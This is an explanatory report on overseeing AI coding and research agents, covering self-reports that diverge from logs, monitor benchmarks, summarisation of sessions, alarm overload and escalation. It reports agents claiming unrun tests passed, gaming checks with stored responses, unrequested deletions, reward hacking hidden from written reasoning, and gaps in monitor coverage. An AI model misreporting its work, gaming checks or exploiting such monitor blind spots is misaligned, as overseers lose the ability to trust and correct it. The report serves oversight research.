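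On average, agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps. The index was positive in 39% of the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, and its median was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the index rose with divergence from the plan (correlation 0.55), and where agents had diverged most, their reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the log.

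Part of this rise follows from the definitions. The index can be positive only when the agent departs from the plan, because if every planned step appears in the log in order, anything in the report that fits the plan also fits the log. But the definitions don't require the index to be positive even when the agent does depart, and the relationship hardly changed when the researchers accounted for the lengths of the three records. The drift is probably real, but it may be weaker than the correlation suggests.

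The data can't show why this happens. Training may favour coherent stories, or the model may use its plan as an outline for the report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich stress that their results do not show an intention to mislead. An overseer could still be misled, because a developer who approved a plan and then reads a report that resembles it has little reason to suspect that the agent did something else. Developers who read only the plan and the result are especially at risk.

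### "All tests pass"

Four claims from the study show how an accurate report and an inaccurate one can look alike.

| Claim in the self-report | What the log contains | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Twelve actions that read files or searched the text of test files, but none that ran a test | No |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | File reads, three edits and a status check, but no push | No |
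| "Created PR #117." | Eleven commands that inspected an automated run, but none that created a pull request | No |
| "Posted PR review comment on PR #22." | One command that posted a review comment | Yes |

Searching test files shows which tests exist, not whether the code passes them. In this case the agent reported an outcome without taking the action that would have established it. About a third of all claims in the reports were about outcomes. These are harder to check than claims about actions. To support a claim that a bug is gone, for example, a report has to link to the test that showed this, not just to the edit meant to fix it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that interfaces mark outcome claims for which the log contains no such check.

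The researchers draw no conclusion about how often self-reports are false. A language model compared claims with logs and labeled 35% of the claims unsupported, but it failed a reliability test. The researchers judged 99 of its cases by hand without seeing its labels.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| By hand: supported | 29 | 7 |
| By hand: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model and the researchers agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, which is only slightly better than chance (Cohen's κ was 0.19, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). The model accepted 66 claims and the researchers 36. Because the model was too lenient towards the agents, the researchers regard 35% as a lower bound.

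The hand-judged share, 63 of 99, is no better as an estimate, because the researchers spread this sample across the model's verdicts and left out claims that the fixed rules had settled. An unsupported claim can also be true, for instance if the developer ran the tests outside the session. The result is still a warning to companies that want a separate model to check their agents' reports, since that model may be lenient too.

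### Decisions that the user never hears about

A monitor that picked out the few decisions worth checking would help an overseer more than a longer report would. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a test of this ability. Each of its three parts covers a different kind of decision that users can miss.

| Part | What the monitor must find | Example | Size |
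|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | A choice that the written requirements leave open | How to score unanswered questions, which can reverse a ranking | 484 missing requirements in 100 tasks |
| SilentSwap | Code that departs from the requirements but passes the existing tests | Accepting answers with a similar meaning instead of exact matches | 500 changes in 100 tasks |
| FeedbackTrace | A decision in a real session that the user later objected to | Deleting saved data during a cleanup | 100 sessions |

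The first two parts are artificial. The researchers made SpecGAP by deleting requirements from complete task documents, and SilentSwap by planting changes in working code. The FeedbackTrace sessions come from SWE-chat. The monitor receives each session only up to the moment before the user objects, so it has to detect the problem without that objection.

Sun and colleagues also organise the record for the monitor into a graph they call the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. Fixed rules build the graph, without a language model. The rules first cut the record into pieces of evidence, such as one command with its result, and give each piece an identifier and a link to its source. They then group the pieces that belong to one activity. In a session, a group contains the user's request, the agent's actions and its reply. In a code project, it contains a condition, an operation and a result. Finally,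 the rules collect related groups into larger units and connect these units where the record shows an explicit link.

In the invented database example, one group would hold the request to speed up the invoicing report, the command that deleted 1,312 rows, and the agent's statement that duplicate records were gone. These entries are far apart in the log, but together they show that nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

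The monitor receives only part of the graph at a time. For a session, it receives the groups sorted by task, in their original order, with the latest task marked as current. For a code project, it receives the parts that match the task document, their immediate neighbours, and the relevant passages of the document and the code. A language model then selects the decisions the user should check.

The researchers tested eight models as monitors, each with the original record and with the graph. The table gives their average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

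| | Identifying the decision: original record | Identifying the decision: graph | Locating the evidence: original record | Locating the evidence: graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| SilentSwap | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| FeedbackTrace | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The graph helped in most comparisons, but the monitors were still far from reliable. In FeedbackTrace, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in about half of the sessions when given the original record, and in 56% when given the graph. They improved more at locating evidence than at identifying what the agent had decided. The evidence scores are more trustworthy because fixed rules produced them, while two language models graded how well the monitors identified decisions.

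Long records made the task harder. Three of the monitors cited correct evidence in 67% of the shortest third of the FeedbackTrace sessions, but only 42% of the longest third. In the long sessions, the graph raised that rate by 11 percentage points. Selecting and arranging the record can therefore help a language model that already has access to all of it, as it can help a person with limited time.

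All 100 of these sessions contain a decision worth raising, so the scores don't show how often a monitor would interrupt users needlessly. They also measure the performance of monitors, not people. Sun and colleagues added a review based on the graph to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks adapted from documented problems. In one, the checks of an online service had passed only because the agent reused a stored response, and Codex disclosed this only with the review. The five cases show what such a review could bring to a user's attention, but not whether users would make better decisions. Better displays have often increased the confidence of people who check traces more than their accuracy.

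### Findings without their limits

A summary can mention an action but leave out a condition that limits what the action proved. An agent might test a new export function on invoices in only one currency, then report that the function "handles invoices correctly". This claim counts as a mention of the test under the omission measure, but a developer whose customers pay in several currencies would need to know that only one was tested.

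Nobody seems to have measured this loss in coding agents' self-reports, but there is evidence from summaries of research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader:

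- The summary replaces a statement about particular or counted people with one about a whole category.
- It turns a result in the past tense ("reduced") into a general truth in the present tense ("reduces").
- It turns a description into a recommendation.

One abstract reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The result applied to two specific weekly doses, and the drug had no effect on body mass index. A summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the doses, the period and the comparison with a placebo, and a reader could take it as a general assurance of safety.

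Other changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted were milder. In summarizing a study on weight-loss surgery, DeepSeek changed the abstract's statement that surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers to "is associated", but kept the restriction to adults with obesity. The researchers did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified, so their figures measure departures from the original text, not medical errors.

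The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and of the summaries of them, contained a broad conclusion of this sort.

| | Simple request for a summary | Request that forbids inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion overall, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with this instruction. Lowering the "temperature", the setting for how random a model's wording is, worked better. The odds were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7.

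Summaries can keep these limits. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the full articles with summaries that experts had written for physicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries and the articles did not differ significantly in how often they contained broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the AI-written summaries as in the experts' summaries.

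### Research reports by newer systems

The models in that study are now old, and there seems to be no direct replication on current ones. The closest later test is *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026). It examines "smoothing" in systems that read many documents and write a report with citations. Smoothing occurs when a system takes a conclusion that its sources partly support and states it more strongly or broadly than they justify.

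In one example, a report called one way of building image generators more promising than another. In one source it cited, the favoured approach won a human evaluation but lost on a benchmark, and other cited papers found that rival or mixed designs were competitive. A reader who followed the citation to the human evaluation would have found the claim confirmed.

To detect such cases, Singha Roy and colleagues had one language model search all the cited documents for evidence that supported a conclusion, and another search them for evidence that limited or contradicted it. They grouped the evidence by topic, so that findings on the same point appeared together, and had a model rate each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. They count conclusions rated 3 or higher as materially smoothed and those rated 4 or higher as severely smoothed. The table gives the results for the largest of the four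 sets of questions, with over 400 conclusions from each system.

| System | Rated 3 or more | Rated 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

The exact percentages depend on the judgement of language models, and a model that looks for counterevidence in many research papers will usually find some. The differences between systems are more informative because all of them went through the same procedure. Peters and Chin-Yee had recommended Claude for summarising research, but here the two Claude models smoothed about twice as many conclusions as the two GPT-5.6 models. The tasks were different, so this doesn't refute the earlier finding, but an organisation should test the system it uses on its own kind of report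 instead of relying on an old ranking.

Singha Roy and colleagues think shallow reading contributes to the problem, and note that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. But Luna was one of the two best systems, so reading habits can't explain most of the differences between the systems.

These results show a limit of drill-down links for overseers. A link from a conclusion to a supporting passage helps an overseer catch a claim that has no support, such as "all tests pass" in a session where no tests were run. But the link can mislead when the claim is merely too broad, because the passage does support part of it. The overseer would also need a link to the evidence that most limits the claim.

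### Shortcuts that disappear from the reasoning

An overseer who distrusts an agent's self-report can read its written reasoning, which may mention a shortcut that the report leaves out. Training can make this reasoning a less reliable source. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) presents Google's approach to safety for a new model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the evidence on reasoning, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the relevant passage.

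The passage is about reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. For example, it might write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Google analysed a small training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions that go with reward hacking | Up 26% |
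| Terms about hacking in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If hacks became 26% more common, as the first row suggests, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from 11 to 46, while those mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. An overseer who searched the reasoning for mentions of hacking would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

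In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. This was a small run and not part of any production model, so 36.4% is not Gemini 4 Argon's rate. Even at the start, about one hack in nine went unmentioned. Google could detect the increase because it also examined the solutions. Overseers can do the same if they have access to the code and the log.

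## How can a dashboard condense thousands of sessions without hiding the one that matters?

An analyst responsible for thousands of sessions can't check the code and log of each one, so software has to choose which sessions the analyst reads. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes overseeing agents as allocating attention, whereas older software mainly needed commands. A dashboard allocates attention whenever it ranks, groups or leaves out a session. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published an unusually detailed account of one way to do this, in which a model summarises every interaction and then summarises the summaries.

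### Summaries of summaries

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. The company expected some of its users to attempt spam and fraud, but it couldn't list every possible harm in advance. The usual safeguard is a classifier that scores each interaction for known kinds of harm. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe what Anthropic added to its classifiers:

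1. A language model reads one interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that such models process). It writes a structured summary of a few hundred tokens, covering what the user wanted, any effects in the real world and details such as the language used.
2. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on that user. The report breaks the activity down by type, discusses possible harm and cites representative interactions.
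3. The model also assigns a harm tier, using definitions and examples in its instructions. The tier decides whose activity people review.

For a user with 300 interactions of 100,000 tokens each, the first step would reduce 30 million tokens to about 90,000. The second would condense those into a report a person can read in a few minutes.

Sumers and colleagues use click farms to explain why scoring each interaction separately is not enough. A click farm defrauds advertisers by generating clicks from people or programs with no interest in the product. A single request to click a button could come from a click farm or from someone testing a website. The figures in this table are invented.

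| | Software tester | Click farm |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions | 400 | 400 |
| Request in each | Click one button | Click one button |
| Fraud score of each | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Total of the scores | 8 | 8 |
| What the summaries show together | 400 clicks in one company's unfinished app | 400 clicks on adverts across 90 websites |

These two users have identical scores, so no formula based on the scores could separate them, and a lower threshold would flag both. Only the website addresses reveal the fraud, and the classifier dropped them when it turned each interaction into a number. The summaries are also a garbling of the interactions, in Blackwell's terms, but they keep the fact that this decision depends on.

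The result also depends on how the system groups the summaries. If the same click farm used 200 accounts for two clicks each, a report on any one account would look harmless. Anthropic has a separate system, Clio, that looks for patterns across many users.

The summarising model has instructions to flag plainly harmful activity even if no definition covers it. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which its instructions had not mentioned. That is encouraging for overseers worried about unforeseen faults, such as the deletion in the invented database example, but one success doesn't show how many unforeseen harms the model missed.

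### What the audit tested

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team checked summaries of single interactions, written by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against the original text. The interactions included both real activity and the company's own attempts at misuse. The reviewers rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. Both figures include summaries with minor deficiencies.

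These averages don't show how well the summaries covered the interactions that mattered most. Suppose 10 of 10,000 interactions are harmful, and 200 summaries (2%) leave out something important. Those 200 could include the summaries of all 10 harmful interactions, and an audit would still find 98% of summaries complete. The team could have reported a separate rate for the deliberate misuse in its sample.

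The reports on whole users received a weaker test. Sumers and colleagues explain that these reports are harder to assess because they contain more inference. A reviewer read the report and, if it seemed to describe a violation, opened the interactions it cited and a random sample of the user's other interactions. The team found the reports highly reliable but published no figure for reliability. It also used the reviewers' judgements to calculate recall, the share of harmful users that the system catches. Reviewers had no reason to check the interactions if a report seemed harmless, so the recall calculation probably missed harm that was absent from the reports.

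The cited interactions and the random sample protect against different mistakes. Citations let a reviewer confirm that an alleged event happened, but the model chose them and may have chosen unusual ones. A random sample helps test whether they are typical. If 60% of a user's interactions really are clicks on adverts, a sample of ten should contain about six. The sample is much worse at finding rare events. If only 3 of 300 interactions are harmful, a sample of ten has about a 10% chance of including even one.

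Both safeguards start only after a session's summary has raised concern, so they help mainly against false accusations and can't catch a problem that the summary left out.

Anthropic seems to have kept the method in use. C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude*, from August 2025, lists it among the company's tools for detecting large-scale harms such as influence operations. Classifiers remain the main filter. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes several running at once, each detecting a particular type of violation, alongside human review. The volume makes it hard to read many cases closely. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

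### Alarm overload in control rooms

Operators of industrial plants faced too many alerts long before anyone monitored AI agents. On 24 July 1994, a severe electrical storm disturbed a refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and some five hours later about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the investigation report by the UK's Health and Safety Executive, explains that liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, while the control system showed the valve as open. Too many alarms made the operators' response less effective, and their screens did not give them the process overviews they needed.

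The operators thus had too much detail and too little summary. An overview comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out might have exposed the false valve reading. Alarms were one of several causes HSE lists, along with poor maintenance, a modification nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association published EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems, with HSE's support. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* still lists it among its references on good practice. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* gives the guide's two best-known limits. An operator should receive on average no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics* (2021) defines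 an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes, lasting until the rate falls below five per ten minutes.

Real plants have far exceeded these limits. Human Factors 101 quotes an account of an Esso site where investigators counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, about 12 a minute. At one alarm every ten minutes, there would have been 72. According to ABB, which sells control systems, operators are not accountable under the guide for missing an important alarm if managers have failed to reduce the alarm rate to a reasonable level. It would be fair to apply the same principle to analysts.

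The limits themselves do not carry over to AI oversight, because the work behind each alert differs. One alert every ten minutes comes to 48 in an eight-hour shift. If opening a session and reading its log takes 20 minutes, those 48 alerts need 16 hours. A company could instead set the limit by

alerts per shift × minutes per alert ≤ minutes in the shift

With 480 minutes and 20 minutes per alert, the analyst can handle 24 alerts, and fewer if the job includes anything else.

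### Grouping and priorities

The easiest way to reduce the load is to remove alarms that nobody can act on. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* states that every alarm should be useful and relevant to the operator and have a defined response. An alert that analysts always close without acting does not meet this standard.

Grouping alerts reduces the load further. *Principles for alarm systems design*, a Norwegian guideline, describes aggregated alarms, which combine several basic alarms into a more precise description of a system's state. On an analyst's dashboard, an unexpected password, a connection to a live database and a large deletion could be combined into one alert that an agent is changing customer data without permission. This would be shorter and easier to understand than three separate alerts.

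Grouping by type is riskier. If 40 sessions triggered the same password alert, the dashboard might show one line, "credential use (40)". If one of those sessions reached live customer data, it would be hard to find, particularly if the other 39 were harmless. The dashboard could at least give the line the priority of its most serious session and name that session.

Operators use alarm priorities to decide what to deal with first. ABB reports that EEMUA 191 recommends giving 5% of alarms high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. For the 209 monthly alerts in the earlier example, that would mean about 10, 31 and 167. This split prevents designers from marking everything as urgent, but a month with 30 serious incidents would need more than 10 high-priority alerts. Priorities also don't help operators notice problems that never trigger an alarm.

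The Norwegian guideline also defines a set of key alarms that stays visible and usable during an overload and must include every important safety-related alarm. It distinguishes filtering, which removes an alarm completely, from suppression, which takes it off the main display but keeps it available at a more detailed level. Analysts can still find a wrongly suppressed alarm if they look for it, which is impossible once an alarm has been filtered.

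### Requests to approve an agent's actions

Coding agents can produce something like an alarm flood when they ask for permission before each command. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a 93% approval rate for permission requests from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97%. The two figures may not cover the same prompts, so the rise may not be real.

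A high approval rate also doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfectly careful person would approve 97% of them. To test whether people were careless, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

| | Dangerous commands blocked | Share of 1,053 |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 | 13.6% |
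| Automatic check ("auto mode") | 937 | 89% |
| Testers only | 6 | 0.6% |
| Automatic check only | 800 | 76% |

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits the idea that repeated requests make people less attentive, although testers who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start.

Anthropic did not publish how often the testers rejected harmless commands. If they rejected 3% of them, the rate at which ordinary users reject requests of any kind, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.8 and their criterion (c) about 1.5. On that rough estimate, they were poor at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones and very reluctant to reject anything.

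The testers worked in a prepared environment, so they had less to lose than developers with their own code. Anthropic was also testing a product it wanted to make the default. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these weaknesses to explain easily.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, 13 times the rate for single commands. Plans arrive less often than commands and describe the work in terms of what the user wants, so they are closer to a gist than a line of code is. But users may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a danger in one. Agents also abandon many of the steps they plan.

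Mitchell and colleagues recommend a middle option between the two, called batch review. The agent finishes a logical unit of work, and the person then reviews all its changes together. This makes related actions easier to judge, but the person sees a deletion only after it has happened, so irreversible commands still need approval beforehand.

People who find the requests tiresome also switch them off. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without an approval request. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks disabled. An organisation that counts approval requests as oversight would have to exclude all of these sessions.

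### The monitor as first reader

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the automatic check in March, and in August the company began making it the default for many users. A model now reads most of the risky commands before a person does, or instead of one. If it blocks three commands in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. The question of how much detail to show therefore also applies to the monitor.

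The first version worked in two stages. A quick filter blocked anything doubtful, and a slower stage then reconsidered what the filter had blocked.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed almost all the false alarms but missed more of the dangerous actions. The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 real cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

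This monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose and the results of its tools, partly so that the agent can't talk the monitor into approving something. When the developers put this material back, the monitor did worse on the test of dangerous actions. When they tried removing the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

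The restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, from September 2026, gives a different reason to be careful with an agent's account of its work. Each of its 19 tasks had a correct and a faulty recommendation. In the most elaborate account of its work, the assistant explicitly said it had rechecked one requirement, which was false for the faulty recommendations. The table gives the averages for all five models when the reviews did not name the restaurant.

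| Account shown | Faulty work rejected | Sound work rejected | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Four steps | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| One step per requirement | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| The same, with a claim to have rechecked | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Longer accounts made monitors more likely to reject work but changed little about how well they told correct work from incorrect work. The longest account led to no more rejections than the next longest, so length alone does not explain the shift. Chen and colleagues suggest that each claimed check gives the monitor something else to confirm. When no review confirmed that a restaurant met a requirement, some models then treated the restaurant as having failed it.

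Even when every review named its restaurant, three of the five models rejected more sound work as the accounts grew. The share of sound work rejected rose from 5% to 30% in one model and from 25% to 65% in another. The second model's stated confidence also didn't help identify its mistakes. Across the whole experiment, it averaged 94.4 out of 100 when the model wrongly rejected sound work and 94.9 when it correctly accepted it.

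For an analyst, these rejections are extra alerts. Out of 1,000 recommendations, half of them faulty, the models would miss 7 faults with no account. With a detailed account, they would miss none but reject 105 more sound recommendations. Chen and colleagues calculate that the detailed account is worthwhile only if a missed fault does about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. Missing a deletion of customer data might well do that much harm, but a company could get the same effect by telling the monitor to be stricter.

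The evidence against each faulty recommendation was always on the screen, which may be why the models caught nearly all of them. An agent's account could do more harm where the log is incomplete. The two models that hardly reacted to longer accounts both came from Anthropic, but the experiment can't show why. Still, in both studies the monitor did better when it saw less of the agent's account. A sensible design would have the monitor judge the actions first and only then read the agent's account, for instance to check whether it contradicts the log.

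### What a dashboard can keep within reach

A dashboard for thousands of sessions has to leave almost everything off the first screen, but it can still let the analyst reach the rest. The most familiar way is a drill-down, as with the citations in Anthropic's reports. People seldom open links without a reason, so the linked statement should contain one, such as "Deleted 1,312 rows, no request found" rather than "details". Mitchell and colleagues suggest recording whether overseers ask for more information when the stakes rise, because those who no longer ask have probably stopped reviewing. They warn that employers could misuse such records to rate their staff.

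Drill-downs start from what the summary mentions, so the analyst also needs some sessions that no alert selected. The size of the sample determines what it can prove. If a share p of unflagged sessions is faulty, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of unflagged sessions are faulty, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. An analyst who reads 300 unflagged sessions and finds nothing wrong can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 1% are faulty. But with 9,791 unflagged sessions, more than 90 could still be faulty. If only one is, as in the earlier example of the monthly alerts, the sample has a 3% chance of including it. Random samples can measure how much a dashboard misses and reveal fairly common kinds of fault, but they are a poor way to find a single bad session.

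The analyst could select sessions by what the agent did, even when the summary looks innocent. Irreversible commands made up only 0.3% of the logged actions in the SWE-chat sessions, so a simple rule could send every large deletion to a person for review. Such a rule would still miss harm that looks like routine work. Privacy also limits sampling. Sumers and colleagues note that having people read customers' unflagged conversations raises concerns, which a company checking its own agents can resolve more easily.

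The dashboard should also count what nobody examined. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog rud.is, describes uneven coverage in Anthropic's monitoring of its own internal traffic.

| Internal traffic | Share the monitor reads |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning from common agent software | All |
| Other written reasoning with signs of tool use | 5% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% |
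| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

In the first two rows, the monitor reads only what the model wrote, not the request it was answering. A second stage removes false alarms, and about 50 sessions a week reach human researchers. If an agent takes one harmful action of the kind in the third row, the fuller monitor has about a one in four chance of reading it, so the absence of an alert is very weak evidence that no such action occurred.

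Suppose a monitor examines a random 2,500 of 10,000 sessions and flags 50. A dashboard that reports "50 of 10,000 flagged" would suggest that the other 9,950 sessions are fine. If it instead reported "50 of 2,500 flagged, 7,500 not examined", an analyst would expect about 150 more flags among the unexamined sessions.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant for internal use turned off both the blocking of dangerous biological content and the recording of flags, so reviewers received no alerts. Anthropic later had a model search the chats, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from the company's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 randomly chosen deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The random sample came from transcripts the model had already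 flagged, so it could not show what the model had missed. A dashboard line reading "0 flags recorded today, 40 expected" might have exposed the fault much earlier.

A dashboard can compare a single agent's activity with what is normal, just as it can compare today with a normal day. Suppose 999 sessions delete three rows each and one deletes 1,312. The average rises from 3 rows to 4.3, which few analysts would notice, but the maximum rises from 3 to 1,312. A dashboard could show the largest value next to the average, along with anything an agent has done for the first time, such as connecting to a new database. No experiment seems to have tested yet whether this helps analysts catch more misbehaviour.

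Comparing users with their own past also misses some cases. A click farm that clicks on the same number of adverts every day never deviates from its usual behaviour, so it stands out only when compared with other users.

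## What should an escalation report keep, and what gets lost on the way up?

Once an analyst finds the session that matters, the report still has to reach someone with the authority to act, often through one or two managers who each shorten it. In the invented database example, the analyst wrote that there was no known effect on customers, and the executive couldn't tell whether anyone had looked for one.

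### Uncertainty absorption

In 1958, the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon named this loss uncertainty absorption. Hansen and Borch (2021) explain in *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* that people pass on their conclusions "instead of the evidence itself". The next reader can hardly judge whether the message is correct and has to rely on trust in the source and some knowledge of its biases.

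In March and Simon's example, a researcher turns a pile of questionnaires into a few tables. This is harmless, and no organisation could work if everyone read the questionnaires. Summarising becomes a problem when it removes the doubts as well as the detail, as in this invented chain of messages about the coding agent.

| Writer | Message |
|---|---|
| Analyst | I searched the logs for four of the ten customer tables and found no copying. |
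| Team lead | There is no sign that the agent copied customer data. |
| Head of department | The agent did not copy customer data. |

Suppose there was a 20% chance beforehand that the agent had copied one of the ten tables, each equally likely, and that a search always reveals copying. After four clean searches, the chance is

(0.20 × 0.6) / (0.20 × 0.6 + 0.80) ≈ 13%

The executive therefore takes a statement as settled when it has about a one in eight chance of being false. Nobody lied, and the team lead's sentence is true. Keeping the words "four of the ten" would have barely lengthened the report, and the executive could then have asked for the other six.

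In a survey reported in *When leaders disclose uncertainty*, 299 people recalled a decision of their own, and 52.5% said they had honestly conveyed how uncertain they were. Only one person admitted to overstating the uncertainty, so nearly everyone who wasn't honest about it had understated it. If three people in a chain each had a 52.5% chance of passing on the doubts honestly, the doubts would reach the top intact about one time in seven. This is only a rough illustration, because the survey relied on self-reports and did not study chains of reports.

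AI adds another step to the reporting chain. Hansen and Borch drew on 182 interviews in the finance industry, 45 of them with people who applied machine learning to trading, investment or risk. They argue that the models reduce uncertainty about markets but create a new kind, because nobody can fully explain how some models reach their predictions. A manager who doubts an analyst's conclusion can ask what it is based on, but if the answer is a monitor's score, the analyst may not know how the monitor produced it.

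### The Columbia slide

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During the launch, a piece of foam insulation had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers learned of the strike the next day and spent a week trying to work out how much damage it had done. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how their findings moved up through NASA.

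The engineers used a mathematical model called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will penetrate a shuttle's heat-shield tiles. Earlier tests had checked the model only on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The larger of the engineers' two estimates for the foam was 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the size of the largest piece tested. The board later estimated the foam's volume at 1,200 cubic inches, which is still 400 times the size of that piece.

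Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which meant that hot gas might burn through the wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the engineers discounted this result because the model had overpredicted damage in tests with small pieces and because it did not account for the denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. The second reason was sound but limited. The first relied on the untested assumption that a model that overpredicts damage from a piece the size of a walnut also does so for one the size of a suitcase.

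The team then presented its analysis to the Mission Evaluation Room, the engineering group supporting the flight. One slide covered the tests behind the model. The table lists the slide's contents from top to bottom, mostly paraphrased.

| Place on the slide | Content | What a hurried reader could take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration" | The estimate errs on the safe side |
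| First main point | Crater significantly overpredicted penetration of the tile's coating | The real damage will be smaller |
| Details below it | Soft foam needs significant energy to get through the hard coating | Foam rarely gets through |
| Further details | "It" is possible with enough mass and speed, and foam that gets through can cause significant damage | Something could go wrong, but it is unclear what or how likely |
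| Last main point | The flight condition is significantly outside the test database | There is some technical reservation |
| Last line | The foam was 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 in the tests | Nothing, if the reader has stopped |

The last line undermines the heading. If nobody has tested the model on anything close to this size, the tests can't show that its prediction is conservative. The board printed an analysis of the slide by Edward Tufte, a Yale expert on presenting information. Tufte noted that the heading described the choice of test models, not the predicted damage, and suggested "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" as a more fitting one. The words "significant" and "significantly" occur five times on the slide, with meanings ranging from a detectable effect in a minor test to damage that would kill the crew.

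The slide's heading gave the wrong gist, though the slide contained all the facts needed to doubt it, including the exact figures. To correct the gist, a reader had to reach the bottom, notice that 1,920 and 3 were in the same unit (the slide wrote it in different ways), and draw a conclusion that the engineers had not drawn for them.

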